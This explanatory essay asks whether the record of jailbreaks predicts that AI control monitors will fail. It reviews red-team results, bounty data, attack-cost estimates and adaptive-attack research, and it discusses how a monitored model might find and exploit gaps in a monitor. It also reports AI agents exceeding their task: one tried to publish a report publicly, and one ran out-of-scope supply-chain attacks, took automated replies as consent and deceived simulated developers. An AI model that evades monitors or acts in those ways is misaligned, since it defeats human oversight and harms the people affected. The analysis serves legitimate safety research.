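# What the persistence of jailbreaks predicts about the robustness of AI control monitoring

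## Jailbreaks, monitors and the argument that links them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. People keep finding jailbreaks for leading models, although developers have added filters, offered bounties and tested their products for years. AI control is a separate line of work on measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that the danger comes from the model's own aims or behaviour. Much of this work relies on monitors, which are models or programs that read another AI system's actions or reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Some people argue that the history of jailbreaks is a reason to doubt monitors, because developers who cannot make a chatbot hold out against a determined user are unlikely to make a monitor that holds out against a determined AI.

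### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give help it otherwise refuses. For example, a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and the chatbot refuses. The user keeps changing the request until, on the fifth or fiftieth attempt, the chatbot gives usable instructions.

A safeguard here is any measure against misuse, meaning harm that a person seeks to cause through a model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests. They run other models alongside it to check conversations and block harmful outputs before the user sees them. They also look for malicious users to ban. Most large developers now combine several of these safeguards so that if one fails, the others should limit the damage.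 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth.

Some jailbreaks work once, on one request. Testers worry about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Xander Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, compares them to a recipe, and in *State of Jailbreaks* distinguishes them from the occasional toxic remark posted online. Studies define "universal" differently. AISI looks for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

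A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a defence to test it. It can use static attacks, which it fixes in advance, or adaptive attacks, which it designs against the particular defence or changes according to the responses. The user in the example above was adapting, though clumsily. A defence that stops every static attack on a list may still fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

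### Control and monitors

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an everyday example of a system with a monitor. The agent is a model that writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. It used to ask the user before each risky command, but users approved 97% of these requests, many of them probably by reflex. In the newer "auto mode", a second model acts as the monitor, reading the agent's commands and blocking dangerous ones before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company in which the agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the command and asked the user what to do.

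That story involves no hostile user and probably no hostile model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent might be overeager and go past what the user allowed, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic uses the word "misaligned" only for the last case. The company writes that it does not currently see this case in practice, and it has tuned the monitor to overeagerness and mistakes.

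AI control starts from the case that Anthropic does not yet see. Redwood Research, which introduced the approach, says in *AI Control* that developers have an AI under control if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, explains the idea to security professionals in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* by comparing it to insider threats. A jailbreaker is an outsider trying to get something in, while the monitored model, meaning the AI system whose actions the monitor reads, is more like an employee who already has access and may be working for somebody else.

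A monitor can prevent harm only if its alarms lead to some action. Claude Code's monitor works before a command runs, while other monitors work afterwards. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies have separate models review transcripts of the agents that do their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. Human reviewers then look at what the monitor flags and decide how to respond. The agent has already acted by then, so the benefit lies in catching it before it does more. The audit budget is the number or share of actions that trusted reviewers can examine closely, and it always covers only a small fraction of them.

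Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Making a monitor more sensitive tends to raise both. Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff and on 52 dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real sessions. The full system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary commands and missed 17% of the dangerous ones, a detection rate of 83%. The quick first filter alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous commands, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which few programmers would tolerate for long. Because the sample had only 52 dangerous commands, the 83% is a rough estimate.

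### The argument

One reason to draw on jailbreaks, rather than rely only on tests of the monitors themselves, is that there is little public evidence on monitors. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring, and it concludes that outsiders cannot judge from this how effective the monitoring is. Both companies test with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Jailbreaks have a longer record, and it comes from real people trying hard to succeed. The worry that this record matters beyond chatbots dates from at least 2023, when FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that attackers could defeat all machine learning systems of the time, and that this posed serious problems for existing proposals to align AI.

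Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers have broken every well-tested safeguard.
2. Developers build monitors from the same kind of model as the safeguards.
3. The monitored model may be as able as a human attacker.
4. Therefore monitored models will evade their monitors.

The first premise is close to true. AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The qualifier "well-tested" matters, though, because a safeguard that withstands one red team can still fail against a more determined one. FAR.AI's search in July 2026, which combined publicly documented techniques, found no universal jailbreak in two of the four leading models it tried.

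The second premise holds for the monitors that companies have described. Claude Code's monitor was running on Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general-purpose language models, when the company's engineers wrote about it. Some of the models that check chatbot conversations for misuse are built similarly. A weakness common to language models is unlikely to disappear when a developer uses one as a monitor, but it is less clear how often the weakness matters in that role.

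Evidence for the third premise has grown quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test, and expected it to last. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's model broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. This should worry anyone who thinks monitoring is safe because the monitored model is unskilled. But a monitored model would also have to escape detection. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network or responding to threats, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. A configuration error had also given them more initial access than AISI intended.

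Most of the disagreement is about the step from the premises to the conclusion. The premises concern what attackers have managed and what models may be able to do, while the conclusion is a prediction about what monitored models will do, which does not follow from the premises alone.

### Two claims in one conclusion

"Monitors will be evaded" can mean two things. The existence claim is that the monitor would miss at least one possible harmful action. The use claim is that a monitored model will in practice carry out such an action before anyone catches and stops it.

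The existence claim needs very little support. Anthropic has already shown that Claude Code's monitor has gaps, reporting that it missed 17% of a set of dangerous commands. After Apollo Research, an outside firm, had attacked the monitor and Anthropic had strengthened it in response, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to find its failures. Anthropic says outright that the system does not eliminate risk. Jailbreaks add evidence that someone can deliberately search for such a gap, find it and use it again. This counts heavily against any plan that depends on a monitor that never misses, though hardly anyone in AI control proposes such a plan.

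The use claim requires much more. The monitored model must have some reason to do harm. It must then find an action that the monitor would miss and choose it over the many similar actions that the monitor would catch, perhaps without having been able to try any of them first. It must also finish before an alarm about something else leads a person to investigate. The jailbreak record is mainly evidence about whether a model can find an action that the monitor would miss, and it comes from attackers who could usually fail as often as they liked.

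People who work on AI control mostly assume, for the sake of argument, that a model wants to evade its monitor. Redwood's approach tests whether a model is capable of subverting the control measures and sets aside whether it is inclined to, because the measures should keep people safe even if the inclination exists and nobody has noticed it. Without that assumption, one could reject the use claim on the grounds that today's models have no wish to evade anything. This objection has some merit. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a 2026 proposal for scoring AI systems, multiplies separate scores for misaligned motives, capability and weakened control, so the total is high only when all three are present. Once the motive is assumed, the open question is whether a capable model with bad intentions could find a blind spot and exploit it in time. Jailbreaks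 are partly relevant to that question.

A model can also take harmful actions without trying to evade monitoring. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's programs depend on) against targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model often asked for permission first, and sometimes took an automated reply as consent. It also deceived simulated software developers, but a monitor can easily spot a request for permission. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, and AISI warns that monitoring could become less reliable as models get harder to oversee.

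Which claim matters depends on what a developer asserts in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If the developer asserts that the monitor catches every harmful action, the existence claim is enough to refute it. To refute the weaker assertion that a model attempting serious harm would probably be caught before completing it, a critic has to defend something close to the use claim.

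### Where the two sides part

Redwood Research's post "Why imperfect adversarial robustness doesn't doom AI control" argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, chiefly because researchers usually study jailbreaks in a setting much easier for the attacker than the one a monitored model would face. But *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov et al., ICLR 2026) reports that monitors can fail badly when the monitored model knows about them.

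These positions are less opposed than they sound. One can accept that a well-informed model defeats some monitors and still doubt that jailbreaks of chatbots would have told us so. Direct tests are also becoming more common. AISI, whose red team built much of the jailbreak record, described in July 2026 how it had begun to stress-test the internal monitors of AI companies, and in November it warned that one component of such tests can make monitors look more reliable than they are. Until there are more results of this kind, the dispute turns on how far the jailbreaker's situation resembles that of the monitored model in these respects:

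- Feedback. A user who meets a refusal can normally try again and learn from it. Claude Code's monitor also tells the agent why it blocked a command, but a model whose transcripts someone reviews later may get no signal at all.
- Knowledge of the defence. Attackers can study a public chatbot at leisure, whereas a monitored model may know a great deal about its monitor or almost nothing.
- Audit capacity. A chatbot has to answer on the spot, while a company watching its own agents can send some of the alarms to people, as far as the audit budget allows.
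- The task of detection. A safeguard judges whether a text would help someone do harm. A monitor judges an action in its surroundings, where the same upload of code can be routine or a leak depending on where it ends up.

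## What the jailbreak record shows

There is no general figure for how hard it is to jailbreak an AI model, only a handful of tests that measured different things. AISI timed its own experts, Anthropic counted how often red-teamers got past its filters, and FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak by automated search. The testers also used different criteria for success. In June 2026 AISI announced that it had partly broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, after a few hours of work. A month later the same model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. Both results can be right, because the two teams attacked in different ways and Anthropic had added a safeguard in between.

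### How long experts need

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some took much longer to find than others. An expert jailbroke one leading system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

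The fortyfold rise in six months comes from comparing only two systems, so it may not reflect a trend. AISI warns that progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on which systems and topics one compares. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours. The gap between topics can be just as wide. Davies gives 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason is that developers sometimes build a filter for a single topic and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. Another is that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Models also answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

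Davies estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the parameters can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and the developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer. Jailbreaks of open-weight models are poor evidence about monitors, because a company would normally run its monitors on machines it controls.

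AISI analysed data from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. It found almost no relation between a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into building and testing them. If the same holds for monitors, a developer cannot count on a more capable monitor being more robust.

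AISI's times depend on the attackers' skill as well as the defences. Davies describes safeguards improving and attacks becoming more sophisticated in response. The team that needed 7 hours probably knew more than the team that needed 10 minutes, so the ratio of the two times may understate how much harder the newer system was to break.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed counts come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these models to check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. Sharma and colleagues (2025) described the first system and estimated that it underwent over 3,000 hours of red-teaming. It used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*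 that this design had looked promising, but that further attacks exposed new weaknesses. They then built and tested replacements.

Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme received eight questions about such weapons and looked for a reusable approach that could get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on at least six questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and the table lists an attack as universal only if it succeeded on all eight.

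| System | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |

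Few attempts produced a serious break in any version. Red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found in the older system, and more than 110,000 for each one they found in each of the newer systems. They could keep trying because they lost little beyond time when a query failed.

The improvement from one version to the next is less certain than the rates suggest. Red-teamers found only two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. If it had been as easy to break as the older design, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about one time in four. Combining the results for the two newer systems lowers this to about one in thirteen. Even that calculation overstates the evidence for improvement, because it treats every query as independent, whereas a red-teamer with one good idea may send thousands of related queries. Anthropic also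 changed the questions and the bounty before it tested the two-stage system.

The "none" in the last row covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues write that expert red-teamers working outside it did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters had missed these in 569,000 queries, so the programme's results alone made the system look more robust than it was.

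The final system adds checks on the guarded model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. It was also the most robust system that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated, judged by how often people found vulnerabilities and how quickly they found the first, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks had become hard to find for people of this skill with these tools, but much weaker evidence that none exist.

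### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 experiment comes closer to what an outsider with a small budget could do. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500. They first tested each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack did well enough in a domain, they tested it on a larger set of that domain's requests and finally on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal.

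Of the random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one domain against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these cost an average of about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The attacks the red-teamer picked succeeded far more often than the random ones. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and may care about only one domain. Timm and colleagues estimate that trying combinations one at a time until one works would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

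These estimates leave out the attacker's labour and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. They also measure whether the model gives a detailed, relevant answer, not whether it is accurate or would help anyone do harm.

Biology was the exception for both weak models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. This contradicts the technical results, in which neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The red-teamer's picks included ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes did worse. This fits AISI's observation that safeguards improve unevenly, apparently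 where someone has worked on them.

Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal jailbreak in any domain, and neither did their immediate predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one by their method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

If a share *p* of all attacks of a given kind would work, the chance that *n* attacks drawn at random all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,500 attacks, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. If all 1,500 fail, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks drawn in the same way would have worked. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

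Strictly, only the 1,000 random combinations count as draws in this sense, which loosens the bound to 0.3%. The 500 that the red-teamer chose are evidence about what one skilled person could manage, but they are not a sample from a larger population.

Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations above 100 million, so even with a bound of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could be built from these same 67 parts. An attacker drawing at random would still need more than 300 attempts on average to hit one, so the result does show that this low-effort search works badly against the two models.

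The figure of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning and has the same limits. It is the same for every combination of model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on the two weak models. It mostly reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched. If the team had tested twice as many attacks without success, the figure would have risen even though the safeguards were the same.

More importantly, all 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's responses, such as the automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in February 2026, because using them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to fail. Because the sample included none of these adaptive attacks, the rule of three can't bound how often they would succeed.

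The automated graders may also have missed some successful attacks. Reviewers who checked a sample of 600 responses by hand found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. This probably matters more for the weak models than for the strong ones, because the sample included 100 responses each from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, and the reviewers found no true jailbreaks among them after rechecking disputed cases.

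### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, the company doubled its researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It also tuned the classifiers so cautiously that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. By then, government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak.

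AISI was one of those testers. On launch day, Davies wrote that his team had needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes also worked on tasks in which the model takes several steps using tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his post and describes the result as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Davies was reporting on cybersecurity and on a jailbreak that was not yet universal, so the shorter time than the 7 hours in the earlier biology test does not show that safeguards had got weaker.

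On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so AISI's finding does not seem to have been the trigger.

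Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was real but gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

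White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and return the model to general release (Windows Report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also raises more false alarms on routine programming work. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Paubox, *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

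The officials' remarks confirm the course of events, but the claim that the jailbreak was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market. Anthropic is also the source for the report that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic names Amazon and the government as partners in the review, and either could have contradicted the company.

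Anthropic's statement of June 12 is also hard to reconcile with Davies's post. The company wrote that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak that was concerning and had led to a harmful result. By then, AISI had reported malicious answers and some success with longer tasks. Perhaps Anthropic judged those answers harmless in practice, or perhaps it was referring only to reports like Amazon's. Either way, the two organisations were evidently judging jailbreaks by different standards.

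Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that, as of September, users may use the new version to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained by bypassing the safeguards in June was therefore permitted three months later. Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer forbids. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately forbade a wide range of probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past the safeguards would still be far from anything dangerous. A developer that does this will collect more reported jailbreaks than a careless one, so the number of reports is a bad measure of safety.

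### Judging how bad a break is

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic had begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow, and on how many different offensive tasks the same method works for. It also depends on how much skill and how many attempts an attack requires, and on how easily someone could get hold of the method. The most severe class would include a jailbreak that is already doing devastating damage to, say, a power grid or a banking system. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against jailbreaks in this class as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

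By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on such a scale for what it adds to existing tools. The jailbreaks FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would score high on ease of access, and many would also score high on breadth because they worked in several domains. How much they would add to an attacker's abilities is unknown, because FAR.AI did not test that.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two attacks that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, so an attacker may get worse advice from a jailbroken model. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less, and Timm and colleagues point to newer research in which the loss disappears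 as models become more capable. They conclude that nobody should rely on this loss for safety.

The scale was made for human attackers, and not all of it applies to a monitored model. Whether a method is already circulating online matters a great deal when thousands of users might copy it, but less when one capable system might work out its own way past a monitor. The number of attempts may matter even more for a monitored model than for a user, because each failure could set off an alarm.

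### Breaks persist, but they cost more

The tests use different attackers, success criteria and units, so their results can't be combined into a single curve, but they support two conclusions. The first is that people keep finding jailbreaks, even where developers have tried hardest to stop them. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The second is that jailbreaks have become much harder to find where developers have invested in safeguards. The time the same expert team needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from minutes to hours, and bounty hunters who had found four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older classifiers found none in the latest ones. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences, which developers with weaker safeguards could have copied from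 published descriptions.

This evidence supports the claim that monitors have gaps, but leaves open whether a monitored model could use them. A defence that has survived heavy testing very probably still has gaps, and a developer should plan on that basis. A monitored model's chance of getting through one depends on whether it can carry out the search needed to find it. Human red-teamers spent time and tens of thousands of failed queries on each serious find, and they did not risk being shut down for failing, as a monitored model could be.

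## Why new defences keep being broken

Jailbreaks are a recent case of a weakness researchers have studied since 2013, when they found that an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them. Three papers, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, together tested 34 defences and broke 32 at least in part. The 2025 paper dealt with language models. The reasons these defences failed matter for monitoring because a monitor is also a classifier, which sorts actions into suspicious and harmless ones.

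### Where the errors come from

Nobody could write a rule that covers every dangerous request to a chatbot, so developers train filters on examples. They collect dangerous and safe requests and adjust the filter's parameters until it sorts them correctly. Chatbots learn to refuse in much the same way. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* explains that companies show a model thousands of requests it should refuse, from which it learns to recognise some, but not all, of the others.

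Training and testing a model on specific examples shows how it behaves on those examples, and perhaps on similar ones. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that this is a limited way to find out whether a system covers everything it should. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty line and correct it. A trained model has no such line, so the developer usually adds more examples and trains it again.

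No collection of examples comes close to covering the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Almost all are gibberish, but suppose that 10⁵⁰ are intelligible requests for something dangerous and that a filter misses only one in a billion of them. It would still miss 10⁴¹ requests. The 10⁵⁰ and the miss rate are invented, but any plausible figures would leave an enormous number of errors. Those errors could still be hard to find, because somebody trying these requests at random would need about a billion attempts to find one.

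Attackers rarely guess at random, though. If they can tell how close a failed attempt came, they can use that to choose the next one, which makes the search much shorter. They also have the easier task. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

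Attackers can also combine methods they already know. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models this as a game in which the attacker's advantage includes a binomial coefficient, which counts the possible combinations. Someone who knows 50 methods and combines three at a time has 19,600 combinations to try. In the model, this advantage disappears if the defender can mislead the attacker into using an attack the defender has prepared for. The game is simplified, but the proof shows that the advantage depends on the rules of the contest as well as on the number of errors.

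Finally, attackers usually move second. A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then search for whatever it misses. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences for AI agents, automates this search. If a developer retrains a detector on the attacks that got through, the automated attacker searches again against the new version. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in image classification, in which each new defence stopped a specific attack and researchers then found another that it did not stop.

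### Three rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defence would withstand an attacker who knew the classifier's parameters and how the defence worked. Seven of the defences hid the information that standard attacks use to decide how to change an image, but left most of the classifier's errors in place. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to get that information, and broke six of these defences completely and one partly. Under attack, classifiers with those six defences labelled at most 9% of images correctly.

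The better of the two remaining defences used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to withstand the attacks. The developer looks for parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ a change within some fixed limit, and *L* a penalty for wrong answers. The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. The resulting classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, on a benchmark where an ordinary classifier gets 95% of unaltered images right. This was a real gain, and the attacks by Athalye and colleagues did not refute what its inventors had claimed. But the protection is much weaker against kinds of change that the training left out. Language makes this harder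 still, because an attacker can rewrite an entire request, so there is no obvious limit to put on δ.

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. In 2017 hardly any new defence had faced an adaptive attack before publication, but by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they examined, and found that most added no robustness. The inventors had tested almost all of these defences with adaptive attacks, but often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors about the new attacks, and everyone who replied accepted that they worked.

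So static testing can't fully explain the failures. People who build a defence may also be bad at imagining how others would attack it. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences. For each one, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper, studied the code and designed an attack specific to that defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate this work. Their results show that skilled attackers with full access to a defence usually succeed, but a monitored model might have the skill without that access.

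In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences that protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that someone plants in material an AI agent will read). Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but only in tests that used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the success rate rose from the reported 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

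Four of the 12 defences were detectors, separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs, and these are the most similar to monitors. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful inputs did not look harmful, so the detectors could not have caught them without raising many more false alarms on ordinary text. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem. These results suggest that a monitor would have similar weaknesses, but they overstate how easily a monitored model could exploit them. At least three of the detectors were small classifiers, much less capable than the general-purpose models that companies now use as monitors. The automated attack also received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, information that a developer can easily withhold.

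Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They gave their attackers ample computing power and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This is strong evidence that the errors exist, but one person with a few attempts would have done much worse than 500 people working in parallel.

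Researchers broke 32 of the 34 defences, but this is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas and Athalye and colleagues left out two that came with mathematical guarantees. Still, all three papers found that published test results had made defences look far stronger than they were. A developer's own report that a monitor catches nearly everything deserves suspicion for the same reason until outsiders have attacked the monitor.

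### Defences that have done better

Some newer defences hold up better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a language model trained against a second model that keeps generating new attacks. The success rate of one established automated attack fell from 45.0% on the original model to 7.2%, and that of another fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The tests were the paper's own, and they used general-purpose attacks that nobody had redesigned for this defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of test, so the success rates against a determined attacker are probably higher. Still, the reductions are large, and training against an attacker that keeps adapting has a better record than training on a fixed list of attacks.

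Another approach is to depend less on recognising bad text. In *AutoDojo*, the two strongest defences restrict where an agent may get the details of an action. For instance, an agent sending an email might be allowed to take the address only from the user, not from a web page. An attacker who misleads the model may then still achieve nothing. These restrictions avoid the need for a perfect detector, but only for harms that a developer can rule out in advance.

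### Go programs as a test of capability

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether the problem will disappear as models become more capable, because they play far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives further reasons to expect them to be robust. An opponent can only make legal moves, so there are few ways to attack. The programs also learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. And a Go program need not get worse at ordinary play to become robust, whereas robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

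Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs could run a fixed copy of KataGo on any position but could not read KataGo's parameters. The first exploited a mistake KataGo made about when to end the game. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented the mistake, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

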